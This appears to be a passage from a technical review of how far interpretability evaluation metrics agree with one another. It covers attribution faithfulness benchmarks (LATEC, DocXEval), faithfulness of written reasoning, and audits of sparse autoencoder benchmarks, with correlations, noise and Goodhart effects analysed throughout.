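3. **Compare pairs.** They correlated the model rankings for every pair of benchmarks and compared pairs that shared a concept with pairs that didn't. For the confidence intervals they resampled whole families of models, because related models tend to have similar scores.
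4. **Separate concept from format.** They used a regression to predict each pair's correlation from whether the benchmarks shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The coefficient was 0.28 for format and 0.14 for concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks with a language-model judge and all others, the coefficients were 0.53 and −0.06.
5. **Test suspicious labels.** BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, also reports an accuracy score. This score's average correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks, ignoring signs.

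An explanation metric labelled "faithfulness" could turn out to correlate more strongly with simplicity metrics than with other faithfulness metrics. Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability, which can make a strong model do well on almost every benchmark. A comparison of explanation metrics has a similar problem if it includes methods that are bad in every respect, because their low scores can raise the correlations between metrics that measure different things.

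### Scores that don't depend on the explanation

The design of the test data can also make two metrics agree. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) studied stored fuzzing scores for 500 SAE latents on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of latents. In fuzzing, a language model judges whether marked tokens fit a description.

Neuronpedia had cut the activating texts to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activation, so the middle token was the most active in 91% of them. The middle token was almost always marked in these texts and almost never in the others. Chen's rule is to answer "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, regardless of the description. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of text) was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

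Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version had been used. If the marks in the non-activating texts were in random positions instead, the rule's accuracy would be 0.880, which is not clearly higher than the language models' accuracy. A rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

Simulation scores had a similar weakness. For each of 400 neurons, OpenAI's published test data begin with the five texts that activate the neuron most strongly. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five texts and nowhere else had an average correlation of 0.227 with the actual activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 did not have access to the order of the texts, so it can't have used this rule. The result shows only that a predictor can score 0.160 without using a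 description.

Suppose two language models both rely on the middle token when they score descriptions. Their scores for a latent would depend on how consistently the middle token reveals the answer. The two sets of scores would correlate across latents even if every description were wrong. Researchers can detect this by shuffling the descriptions among the latents and scoring them again. If the scores still agree, the agreement doesn't come from the descriptions.

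Chen did not find that the language models behaved this way. They usually answered correctly on texts where the middle token pointed to the wrong answer, but there were only 16 such texts for each model.

Chen also tested whether the position of the activation changes the order of latents, using simulation scores from a commercial model called Jev. For 49 latents, Jev scored descriptions on the stored texts and on new texts with the strongest activation in a random position. The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the order stayed similar, with a rho of 0.73. Adjusting for how well a rule based on the middle token did on each latent changed rho only slightly, to 0.71. The test did not show that the position cue reorders latents, but it did not rule this out either, because it covered one scorer and one SAE, and Chen did not check whether it could detect a partial reordering.

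The new texts also showed that a scorer can use the descriptions. On those texts, Jev's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions. But a small model that Chen trained on the stored texts learned to rely on the cue. It scored 0.526 on latents it had not seen, and a version trained without descriptions still scored 0.438. On the new texts, the version with descriptions scored only 0.193.

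### Optimising for a metric

A correlation between two metrics may no longer hold once people try to raise one of the scores. Suppose the metrics have a straight-line relationship and a correlation of 0.6, and someone picks an explanation that scores three standard deviations above average on one of them. Its expected score on the other is only 1.8 standard deviations above average. Selection alone causes this gap. A search for high scores may also find explanations unlike any used to measure the correlation, and the measured figure may not apply to them. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) warns that a score can become less valid in this way as developers build systems to raise it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

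Early evidence was fairly reassuring. Zhou and Shah pointed out that comprehensiveness and sufficiency need only the model, the input and the explanation, so a computer can search directly for the explanation with the best scores. Their search ranks the words one at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. They then scored the results on metrics that the search had not targeted:

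| Method | Comprehensiveness (target, higher is better) | Sufficiency (target, lower is better) | Share of words removed before the answer changes (lower is better) | Deletion rank correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25% | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 28% | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 41% | 1.00 |

The search also ranked first on the share of words removed, and third on deletion rank correlation. Zhou and Shah also retrained the model on data in which inserted or replaced words determined the answer. The search found those words about as well as the existing methods did. They concluded that their results largely dispelled the worry about Goodhart's law.

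However, occlusion is a counterexample in their table. It defines a word's importance as the effect of removing that word alone, which is what deletion rank correlation tests, so it gets a perfect score on that metric by definition. Yet it came only fifth of the six methods on comprehensiveness. Whether optimising for one metric improves scores on others therefore depends on the metric. The results also come from one sentiment model, and all the metrics, including the ones optimised for, remove or restore words. The test with known words is stronger evidence because it doesn't use that procedure.

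Optimising the model instead of the explanation is more worrying. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, greatly improved a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on normal test inputs. Both metrics feed the model fragments of text, which look unlike normal inputs, so its behaviour on the fragments can change while its behaviour on normal inputs stays the same. The explanations were no better, and any metric that doesn't use such fragments would have given them the same scores as before. After any optimisation, researchers should measure the correlation again, with at least one metric that uses a different procedure from the optimised metric.

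### Averaging over several criteria

If several metrics measure the same criterion with independent errors, their average is more reliable than any one of them. If they measure unrelated criteria, there is no common quantity for the average to estimate, and it only expresses how much someone values each criterion. For example, suppose three methods have these ranks:

| Method | Faithfulness | Simplicity | Average of the two | Average after adding two more faithfulness metrics with the same ranking |
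|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.75 |

Method B wins when each criterion has one metric. The extra faithfulness metrics add no information about the methods, but they raise the weight of faithfulness from a half to three-quarters, so method A wins. A benchmark that averages the ranks from every available metric therefore gives the most weight to the criterion with the most metrics.

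Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, use formulas with an explicit weight for each criterion. They score explanations from three methods on faithfulness, stability and complexity, then combine the explanations into one, giving the better ones more influence.

Even with explicit weights, the result depends on how a formula rescales the scores. Suppose method A scores 0.81 on faithfulness and 0.2 on simplicity, and method B scores 0.80 and 0.9. A weighted sum, as Chatterjee and colleagues define it, first stretches the scores on each criterion to run from 0 to 1. With equal weights, A and B tie at 0.5, because the tiny gap in faithfulness counts as much as the large gap in simplicity. Another of their formulas, TOPSIS, rates each method by its distance from the best and worst scores and preserves the relative size of the gaps,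 so it gives B 0.99 and A 0.01.

A combined score can still make sense when its parts don't correlate. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs of health. Doctors want to know about all five, whether or not they tend to occur together. A combined score for explanations needs a similar justification, and its weights have to be based on what people will use the explanations for, because they can't be derived from the correlations.

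## Measured agreement for input attributions and written reasoning

In 2024, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* introduced LATEC, a benchmark that tests 17 methods for producing saliency maps. It scores them on 20 metrics, of which 11 measure faithfulness, six robustness and three complexity. The inputs are images, three-dimensional volumes from medical scans, and point clouds, which represent an object's shape as a set of points in space. For each kind of input, the researchers used three datasets and three model architectures and scored 50 inputs for every combination. They then combined the scores across datasets and models and ranked the methods on each metric.

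### Agreement within and between criteria

The published ranks are enough to calculate Spearman's rho for pairs of metrics. These are the averages:

| Pair of metrics | Images (17 methods) | Point clouds (14 methods) |
|---|---|---|
| Two faithfulness metrics | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Two robustness metrics | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Two complexity metrics | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Faithfulness and robustness | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Faithfulness and complexity | 0.0 | 0.2 |
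| Robustness and complexity | −0.1 | −0.3 |

Simpler maps rank higher on complexity, so a positive value means that simpler maps also tended to do better on the other criterion. The table leaves out volumes because the published ranks of all 17 methods there are the same on three of the faithfulness metrics, and mostly follow the order the paper lists them in. This suggests that the scores were tied or missing.

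On images, faithfulness metrics agreed with robustness metrics about as well as they agreed with one another. The faithfulness metrics therefore lacked discriminant validity in Campbell and Fiske's sense, at least for these methods. A real link between faithfulness and robustness could explain the agreement of 0.2 between the two kinds of metrics, but not the low agreement among the faithfulness metrics.

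On point clouds, the correlations between metrics average zero, but some are strongly positive and others strongly negative. Pixel flipping, which replaces the most important features first, has a rho of 0.75 with deletion, which works in much the same way. Its rho with infidelity is −0.77, too far below zero for noise to explain. Part of this disagreement comes from three methods based on the model's attention weights, which pixel flipping ranks 12th to 14th and infidelity ranks first, second and fourth. Without those three methods, rho is still −0.54.

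A reversed scale is an unlikely explanation, because the same two metrics have a rho of about 0.4 on images. The way the researchers prepared the maps may have contributed. They kept only positive importance scores and rescaled every map. This matters for infidelity but not for pixel flipping, which uses only the order of the features.

The relationship between criteria also depends on the kind of input. LATEC ranks methods on each criterion by averaging over that criterion's metrics. For transformers, the rho between the faithfulness and robustness rankings is 0.70 on images and −0.72 on point clouds. On point clouds, LIME comes second on faithfulness but last on robustness, while the attention methods take the top three places on robustness but do poorly on faithfulness. Someone who had tested only images might conclude that faithful methods are generally robust.

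The LATEC study tested agreement differently, by checking whether the ranks each method received from different metrics were closer together than random ranks would be. On images, they were in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for four other methods, including Occlusion and DeepLIFT. Agreement about one method may not extend to the others. Kernel SHAP, for example, ranks 13th or lower on nine of the 11 faithfulness metrics for images, so the metrics mostly agree that it is bad, but they may still disagree about which method is best.

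The three complexity metrics agree almost perfectly because they all treat each pixel separately, but the researchers doubt that they measure what people mean by a simple image. A map with a few scattered pixels counts as simpler than one with a single compact region, so methods that highlight compact regions rank as complex, even though the maps they produce looked more localised and less noisy to the researchers.

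### Stronger agreement on documents

*DocXEval* (2026) reports much more agreement among faithfulness metrics. The researchers tested 13 attribution methods, using eight datasets and four models that process documents such as forms and receipts. They ranked the methods by each metric, separately for each model and dataset, then calculated Spearman's rho between the rankings. This avoids pooling raw scores from different datasets, but the study covers only 13 methods, so the correlations may not hold for others.

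| Faithfulness metric | Correlation with the others |
|---|---|
| Area over the perturbation curve, area between perturbation curves, faithfulness estimate, faithfulness correlation, sufficiency | Strong within this group |
| Sensitivity-n | About 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Monotonicity correlation | Weak, and only with the faithfulness estimate |
| Infidelity | None |
| Monotonicity | None |

The area between perturbation curves compares the effect of removing the most important features first with that of removing the least important first. It therefore includes much of what the area over the perturbation curve measures, so the two are almost certain to correlate. Sufficiency's agreement with the other metrics is more informative, because when features are redundant, a metric based on keeping features can rank explanations in the opposite order from one based on removing them. On documents, this evidently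 didn't happen often enough to reverse the rankings of whole methods.

The researchers link the missing correlations for infidelity and monotonicity to these metrics' failure to distinguish between the explanation methods. Monotonicity gives an explanation a score of 1 if the model's output moves in only one direction as features change in order of importance, and 0 if it ever reverses. The researchers changed 1% of the features at a time, so a single reversal in about 100 steps resulted in a 0, and most explanations scored 0. Infidelity gave nearly identical scores to every method except the two based on attention. In statistical tests, all or nearly all the methods were indistinguishable on both metrics.

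This is good evidence that the two metrics were useless in this setting. The missing correlations add little to that evidence, because a metric that gives almost every method the same score can't agree with any other metric about their order. The results also don't show that infidelity would fail with different settings. When a metric's scores barely distinguished the methods, the LATEC researchers adjusted its settings before ranking them, whereas *DocXEval* stayed close to the original version of infidelity, which adds random noise to the inputs.

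Agreement may have been stronger on documents because the metrics shared more settings. Those that replaced features used the same feature groups, such as whole words or image patches, and the same replacement values. In LATEC's image tests, by contrast, pixel flipping replaced pixels with black, region perturbation used random values, and insertion started from a blurred image. Nobody has tested whether this explains the difference, and the two studies also used different models, methods and data. Rerunning LATEC's metrics with one common replacement would be a fair test.

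Metrics can also favour methods that share their settings. Occlusion, which ranked first on faithfulness in *DocXEval*, covers parts of the input with the same replacement values as the metrics used to evaluate it. In LATEC's image results, Occlusion ranks third on region perturbation, which also replaces whole regions, but 16th on pixel flipping, which makes much finer changes. LATEC attributes the high rank to the similarity between the method and the metric.

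Even when metrics agree about which methods are good, the explanations can conflict. Of the 13 methods tested in *DocXEval*, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and raw attention did best overall, but they gave different explanations of how one model classified scanned documents. Up to 80% of the features that raw attention ranked as most important belonged to the image, whereas Integrated Gradients ranked the text as most important. The metrics therefore didn't settle whether the model relied on the words or on the look of the page.

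### Does a shared procedure explain the agreement?

Variants of one procedure usually agree. In *DocXEval*, faithfulness correlation ranked the methods similarly whether it removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the features. Among LATEC's robustness metrics on point clouds, the local Lipschitz estimate and max sensitivity, which both make small random changes to the input, have a rho of 0.99. Relative input stability and relative output stability, which also resemble each other, have a rho of 0.96. But continuity, which moves the object step by step, has a rho of only −0.10 with the local Lipschitz estimate.

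The two benchmarks also provide a rough test of the pattern, because both include a metric called effective complexity. In LATEC, the metric counts how many importance scores exceed a threshold. It needs only the map, like the other two complexity metrics, and agrees closely with them. In *DocXEval*, the metric also involves changing the input and running the model again. There, it correlates only very weakly with two of the other complexity metrics and not at all with the third, although those three have correlations of 0.54 to 0.66 with one another. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, but these results are what we would expect if agreement depended more on how a metric is computed than on what it is called.

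"Sufficiency" also refers to different metrics in different studies. In LATEC, it measures whether inputs with similar saliency maps get the same answer from the model. In *DocXEval*, it measures how the model's output changes as features are replaced in order of importance. LATEC's version has a rho of −0.75 with pixel flipping on point clouds, while the *DocXEval* version correlates strongly with the area over the perturbation curve, which is closely related to pixel flipping. These results seem contradictory only if the two versions of sufficiency are treated as the same metric.

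But metrics with similar procedures don't always agree. Faithfulness correlation and the faithfulness estimate both compare importance scores with changes in the model's output. The two correlate strongly on documents, but their correlation is only 0.13 on LATEC's point clouds. Faithfulness correlation agreed better with the area over the perturbation curve than with sensitivity-n, even though its procedure is more like that of sensitivity-n, which also removes random groups of features.

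Metrics can also disagree because one corrects a fault in another. Deleting pixels can produce unnatural images, which the ROAD metric tries to avoid by filling the gaps with values estimated from neighbouring pixels. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* compared metrics on images for each model architecture and found that ROAD correlated negatively with pixel flipping, insertion and deletion. In the combined image rankings, however, ROAD and insertion correlated positively (rho = 0.32), so the sign depends on how the results are combined. If ROAD does correct a real fault, low agreement with the older metrics is a reason to doubt them rather than ROAD, but the correlation alone can't show whether it does.

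For these reasons, five variants of pixel flipping that agree are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

### Complementary metrics or noise?

Researchers often take a low correlation to mean that two metrics measure different aspects of the same property. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, draw this conclusion about uncertainty attributions, which show the features that make a model unsure of its answer. To produce one, they ran a model many times, switching off random parts each time, explained each prediction with an ordinary attribution method, and measured how much each feature's importance varied.

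They introduced a criterion called conveyance, which is whether uncertainty in the model reaches the right features in the explanation. They measured it in two ways:

- **Relative rank improvement** changes a feature to an unusual value and checks whether the feature rises in the explanation's ranking.
- **Uncertainty conveyance similarity** compares the explanation with a mathematical approximation of how uncertainty should spread from the model's interior to the features.

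The researchers tested the metrics on a dataset of wines with 11 measured properties and on images of handwritten digits. For each attribution method, they calculated Spearman's rho between the two metrics across inputs. On the wine data, rho ranged from −0.11 to 0.09, and on the digits it was also close to zero. Schiller and colleagues argue that the weak correlation isn't a problem, because one metric tests expectations about unusual features and the other tests a technical approximation, so the two provide complementary information.

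The two metrics measure different things, so the interpretation that they are complementary is plausible. But the lack of correlation isn't enough to show this, because a metric that produced random numbers would also have no correlation with relative rank improvement. The study's other results suggest that noise or a lack of variation accounts for some of the low correlations.

On the wine data, the SHAP-based attributions were almost random. Across runs with different random seeds, their feature rankings had a correlation of at most 0.01, compared with at most 0.13 for LIME. Any metric that scores such explanations will pick up a lot of chance variation, so correlations near zero between metrics are unsurprising.

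On the digits, the version of uncertainty conveyance similarity that compares rankings hardly varied from image to image. Its standard deviation divided by its mean was 0.000 to three decimal places, which left almost no variation to correlate with anything. Relative rank improvement, by contrast, ranked the attribution methods so differently across digit images that the average correlation between two images' rankings was 0.025.

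The best evidence that the metrics are complementary comes from three other attribution methods on the wine data: Integrated Gradients, Input×Gradient and LRP. Their explanations were stable, with correlations of at least 0.96 between repeated runs. When the researchers switched off random neurons, the methods' average similarity scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.92, which left some room for variation. Yet the correlations between the two metrics were only −0.11 to 0.09. Noise could still explain these low correlations, because the study's reliability checks did not include scoring the same explanation twice with each metric. Relative rank improvement might be stable on average but unreliable for a single wine.

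The metrics agree more about whole methods than about individual inputs. On the wine data, the average scores for the five attribution methods give a rho of 0.72 with neurons switched off and 0.50 with connections switched off, using the version of the similarity metric that compares explanations by angle. With five methods, neither value is significant, and both come mainly from the gap between the three stable methods and the two unstable ones. But they show that a correlation near zero across inputs doesn't rule out agreement about which methods to avoid.

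Rerunning both metrics on the same explanations would show how noisy the scores are. Researchers who call two metrics complementary should also show that each predicts something useful that the other doesn't. For example, relative rank improvement might help engineers find faulty sensor readings, while uncertainty conveyance similarity might reveal errors in the software that produces the explanations.

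### Overlap and causal effect in written reasoning

Tests of faithfulness differ even more for written reasoning. Some researchers alter the reasoning text and check whether the model's answer changes. Others adjust the model's parameters to make it unlearn a fact that the reasoning uses, then check the answer. Still others add a hint to the question and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint when the model uses it. Researchers can also intervene on features inside the model, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*.

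They began by running a model twice on each question, once to answer directly and once with its written reasoning included. An SAE identified which latents were active at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers then measured how similar the two runs were in three ways:

- **Cosine similarity** compares the latents' activations in the two runs, including their strengths.
- **Jaccard similarity** is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.
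- **Recall** measures how much of the activation in the direct run also appears in the run with reasoning.

A fourth metric, the causal score, measures how far the probability of the answer falls when the shared latents' contribution is removed from the direct run. If the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.2, for example, the score is 0.7. The researchers interpret a large drop as evidence of faithful reasoning, because the model's direct answer depends on concepts that are also active when it reasons.

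Across five language models and four sets of questions, the three overlap metrics had negligible to weak correlations with the causal score. The correlations varied widely between layers, and some were negative in early layers. Wang and colleagues also found that 54% of the cases with above-median cosine similarity had an above-median causal score, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The causal score agreed much better with itself across different SAEs than with the overlap metrics. When the researchers used an SAE with a dictionary four times as large, or one with fewer than half as many active latents, the causal scores for the same examples had a Pearson correlation above 0.8. The overlap metrics correlated moderately across the same changes, and Jaccard similarity was the most sensitive to the number of active latents. This fits the pattern for attributions, even though all four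 metrics use the same SAE and the same two runs. The causal score still disagrees with the overlap metrics because they measure which latents are active, while it measures the effect of removing them.

Sensitivity to the choice of SAE probably doesn't explain the lack of agreement. If the causal score's reliability were 0.8 and an overlap metric's were 0.5, their observed correlation could be as high as 0.63, but the split at the median suggests a correlation of around 0.1. This check is rough because the correlation of 0.8 is for scores combined across layers, which may be more stable than scores from one layer.

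A limited range of scores is harder to rule out. Wang and colleagues included only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, to avoid confusing faithfulness with improvements in accuracy. This excludes every case in which the reasoning changed the answer, and those cases might show a stronger relationship. Many causal scores on easy questions were also close to the maximum. For Qwen3-8B, the average causal score on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, was 0.92, which leaves little variation for another metric to match.

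The causal score may also partly measure confidence. However faithful the reasoning, an answer with an initial probability of 0.4 can lose at most 0.4, while one that starts at 0.95 can lose up to 0.95. Qwen3-8B averages 0.92 on ARC-Easy and 0.64 on LogiQA, a harder set of logic questions. The model may reason more faithfully about science, or it may be more certain of its answers. If confidence explains some of the gap, part of the low correlation arises because the causal score rises with confidence and the overlap metrics don't. Researchers could test this by comparing only answers with similar initial probabilities, or by dividing each drop by the initial probability.

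Several checks support the researchers' interpretation. Removing the same number of other active latents had almost no effect on the answer, and whether they removed latents that represent the answer's letter, such as A or B, also made little difference. The results were less reassuring for latents shared on more than 90% of the questions in a set, which may represent the multiple-choice format rather than the content. Leaving these latents in place reduced the average causal score from 0.20 to 0.06 for Llama-3.1-8B on LogiQA, but made no difference for either Qwen model. The causal score can therefore mostly measure a response to the question format in one model and something close to shared reasoning in another, so a correlation averaged over models may not describe either.

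## Measured agreement for sparse autoencoders and circuits

SAEBench (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) is the standard set of evaluations for comparing the many SAE designs available for studying language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of these evaluations. It tested whether each one gives consistent results when rerun, whether its scores distinguish between SAEs, and whether those scores track the truth in artificial data where the truth is known.

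### The six evaluations

| Evaluation | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How accurately a simple classifier recognises a concept, such as French text, from only k latents (five datasets) |
| sae-probes | The same, with 113 datasets and more careful training of the classifier |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | How far removing N latents corrects a classifier trained on biased data |
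| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing N latents damages the classifier for one class but not those for related classes |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model predicts when latents are active, given their descriptions (average over 1,000 latents) |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents alters one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, without altering others, such as its language |

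SCR trains a classifier to recognise a profession from examples in which, say, every doctor is male, so the classifier can rely on gender. It then removes the N latents most associated with gender and measures how much this closes the accuracy gap with a classifier trained on unbiased examples. N is usually 10, but SAEBench reports results for values from 2 to 500.

Three of the six evaluations depend only on when an SAE's latents are active, which the encoder determines. The other three also depend on the decoder, which gives each latent a direction in the model's activations. When Chanin shuffled these directions among the latents of one SAE, the scores for sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability hardly changed, while TPP and SCR fell to about zero and RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29. A design that improves only the decoder could therefore raise some scores and leave others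 unchanged, even if none of the evaluations is faulty.

### Noise between reruns

Chanin ran each evaluation five times, with different random seeds, on one SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B. The last column of the table shows how far apart the scores of two SAEs, each evaluated once, must be to differ significantly at the 5% level. This gap is about 3.93 times the standard deviation.

| Evaluation | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable gap |
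|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

At its usual setting of N = 10, TPP had an average of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.010. By the same formula, two SAEs would have to differ by 0.039 to be distinguished, which is more than the average score itself. Automated interpretability scores for single latents are very unstable, but the metric looks steady here because averaging over 1,000 latents removes most of the noise.

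RAVEL's combined score is steady because changes in its two component scores offset each other. In the published results, it is the average of one score for changing the intended fact and another for leaving the other facts alone. Each of these has a standard deviation of almost 0.02, and their average can be so much steadier only if one tended to rise when the other fell. The combined score therefore hides a trade-off that varies from run to run.

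### Telling SAEs apart

Even a metric with low noise is of little use if the SAEs' scores differ by less than that noise. Chanin trained two sets of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and evaluated them repeatedly during training. The varied set had four SAEs, which used either the BatchTopK or the Matryoshka architecture and had either 50 or 100 active latents. A Matryoshka SAE is trained so that nested portions of its dictionary can each reconstruct the model's activations on their own. The similar set had four Matryoshka designs that differed only in how many nested portions were sampled at each training step. Chanin trained each of these designs three times, from different random starting points.

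For the varied set, the audit divided the spread in scores between SAEs by the fluctuation in one SAE's score from checkpoint to checkpoint. This ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, which measures how closely an SAE reproduces the model's activations. It was 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, at most 4.2 for ordinary sparse probing and only 1.8 for automated interpretability. Automated interpretability scores were steady across reruns, but they were so similar between SAEs that which SAE scored best could easily change from one checkpoint to the next.

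A good score should also rise as an SAE learns. With N = 500, both SCR and TPP fell during training for all four SAEs. At the usual N = 10, TPP rose for all four, but SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. The declines at N = 500 count against both metrics at that setting. They don't quite support Chanin's inference that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, because the measured trends begin after 100 million tokens of training.

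The similar set was much harder to rank. Chanin examined 34 scores, counting each setting of an evaluation separately, and estimated how much of each score's variation came from the design rather than from the random starting point or fluctuation during training. The design accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven scores: four basic measures, including reconstruction error; sae-probes with k = 1 and k = 5; and RAVEL's combined score.

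For nine of the 34 scores, the top-scoring design was different in each of the three training runs. Picking designs at random would produce this result about 38% of the time, or for about 13 of the 34 scores. Chanin therefore treats the nine cases as an illustration rather than as separate evidence.

### Agreement between the evaluations

To compare rankings, Chanin kept only the scores whose spread between SAEs was at least as large as their fluctuation during training. The average Spearman's rho between pairs of scores was +0.44 for the varied set and +0.08 for the similar set. In the similar set, even two settings of sparse probing, k = 1 and k = 10, had a rho of −0.4.

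Each of these correlations covers only four SAEs, so none means much by itself. The averages describe two particular sets, and they include pairs such as SCR with N = 10 and SCR with N = 20, which use nearly the same procedure. Agreement between substantially different evaluations may therefore be lower than 0.44.

Noise lowers agreement more when the SAEs are similar, so it could explain some of the fall from +0.44 to +0.08. How much depends on whether the rankings used each SAE's average score over training, according to the paper's text, or its final score, according to a figure caption. Averaging would cancel most of the fluctuation, so a rho of +0.08 would suggest that the evaluations measure different things. With final scores, noise could explain much more of the fall. In either case, a researcher comparing small changes to a design can't expect these evaluations to rank the same one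 highest.

### Correlation with known features

Real language models don't come with a list of their true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, therefore generated artificial activations from features they had defined themselves. The standard version has 16,384 features, each of which is a direction in a space of 768 dimensions. It produces an activation in four steps:

1. **Choose the active features.** The most common are active up to about 40% of the time and the rarest about 0.05%, and some tend to occur together.
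2. **Apply a hierarchy.** Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. A feature can be active only if its parent is, just as a golden retriever has to be a dog, and only one of a parent's children can be active at once.
3. **Give each active feature a strength.**
4. **Add up the directions**, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant.

The SAE is trained only on these sums, of which each combines about 34 features on average. Because the researchers know the features, they can measure how well the SAE recovered them. One measure, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs latents with features one to one so that their directions match as closely as possible. If w is a latent's direction and d its feature's direction, both with length 1, then:

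MCC = average over pairs of |w·d|

A perfect match gives 1. The other measure, F1, treats each latent as a detector for one feature. Precision is the share of the latent's activations in which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances that the latent detects:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five architectures and seven levels of sparsity, and built artificial versions of three evaluations. In the version of sparse probing, for example, the classifier has to tell whether a particular feature, or a combination such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098", is active. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, so the main tests used the 4,096 most common features, which the SAE had room to learn. The table shows Spearman's rho across the 35 SAEs:

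| Evaluation | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, k = 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations, k = 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, N = 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing correlated best with MCC, with a correlation between 0.48 and 0.87 for every k reported, but it separates good SAEs poorly. With k = 16, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for nearly every SAE, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

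At its usual setting, TPP had almost no correlation with MCC. The correlation was stronger (rho = 0.42) on features that the SAE had no room to learn, where a valid score should have had none.

SCR shows that a fairly high correlation can be misleading. At N = 10, its rho of 0.65 is higher than that of sparse probing on single features. But when Chanin built a perfect SAE directly from the true features, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained ones, so improving one of those 11 until it was perfect would lower its SCR score. At N = 500, SCR tended to rank better SAEs lower throughout.

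The audit also reports that SCR's correlation with MCC at N = 10 ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across artificial datasets with different statistics. Each dataset had only five trained SAEs, so chance could easily produce such a range.

The two ground-truth measures also disagree with each other, so even when every feature is known, researchers still have to decide what makes an SAE good. MCC stays high when latents activate too often, but F1 falls. Chanin counted an evaluation as successful if it tracked either measure, which is reasonable but gives each evaluation two chances to pass.

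Reconstruction error was the steadiest score and separated SAEs better than any other during training, but it can rank architectures in the wrong order. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best despite reconstructing the activations poorly, while another architecture, Matching Pursuit, reconstructed them well without learning the true features.

Chanin recommends avoiding SCR and TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six metrics. The evidence against SCR and TPP is stronger than the evidence for the others. Automated interpretability needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model, so neither could be tested against known features. The training tests used only Gemma-2-2B, though the reruns also covered SAEs for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In the artificial data, features are directions that simply add up, which may not be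 true of features in real models.

### Interpretability and usefulness for steering

None of these tests shows whether an SAE with interpretable latents is more useful. One possible use is steering a model's text by amplifying latents, which Wang and colleagues tested on the 90 SAEs described earlier. They amplified 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE at several strengths. A language model then rated the text from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept (C), followed the user's instruction (I) and read fluently (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

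steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is zero if any rating is zero, so a latent that pushes its concept into gibberish gets no credit.

The overall tau-b of 0.30 between the steering and interpretability scores has a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. It means that the two scores put about 65% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated scores. To control for design, Wang and colleagues calculated tau-b within groups of SAEs with the same language model or architecture, as well as within the groups of equal sparsity described earlier:

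| Shared property | Groups | Average tau-b | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 3 groups of 30 | 0.33 | 0.22, 0.46 |
| Architecture | 5 groups of 18 | 0.26 | −0.20, 0.42 |
| Sparsity | 6 groups of 15 | 0.17 | −0.22, 0.54 |

The average of the three rows is 0.25. Holding sparsity fixed reduced the correlation most, which suggests that the two scores correlate partly because sparser SAEs tend to do better on both. With sparsity fixed, the 95% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.36, so the remaining correlation may be close to zero.

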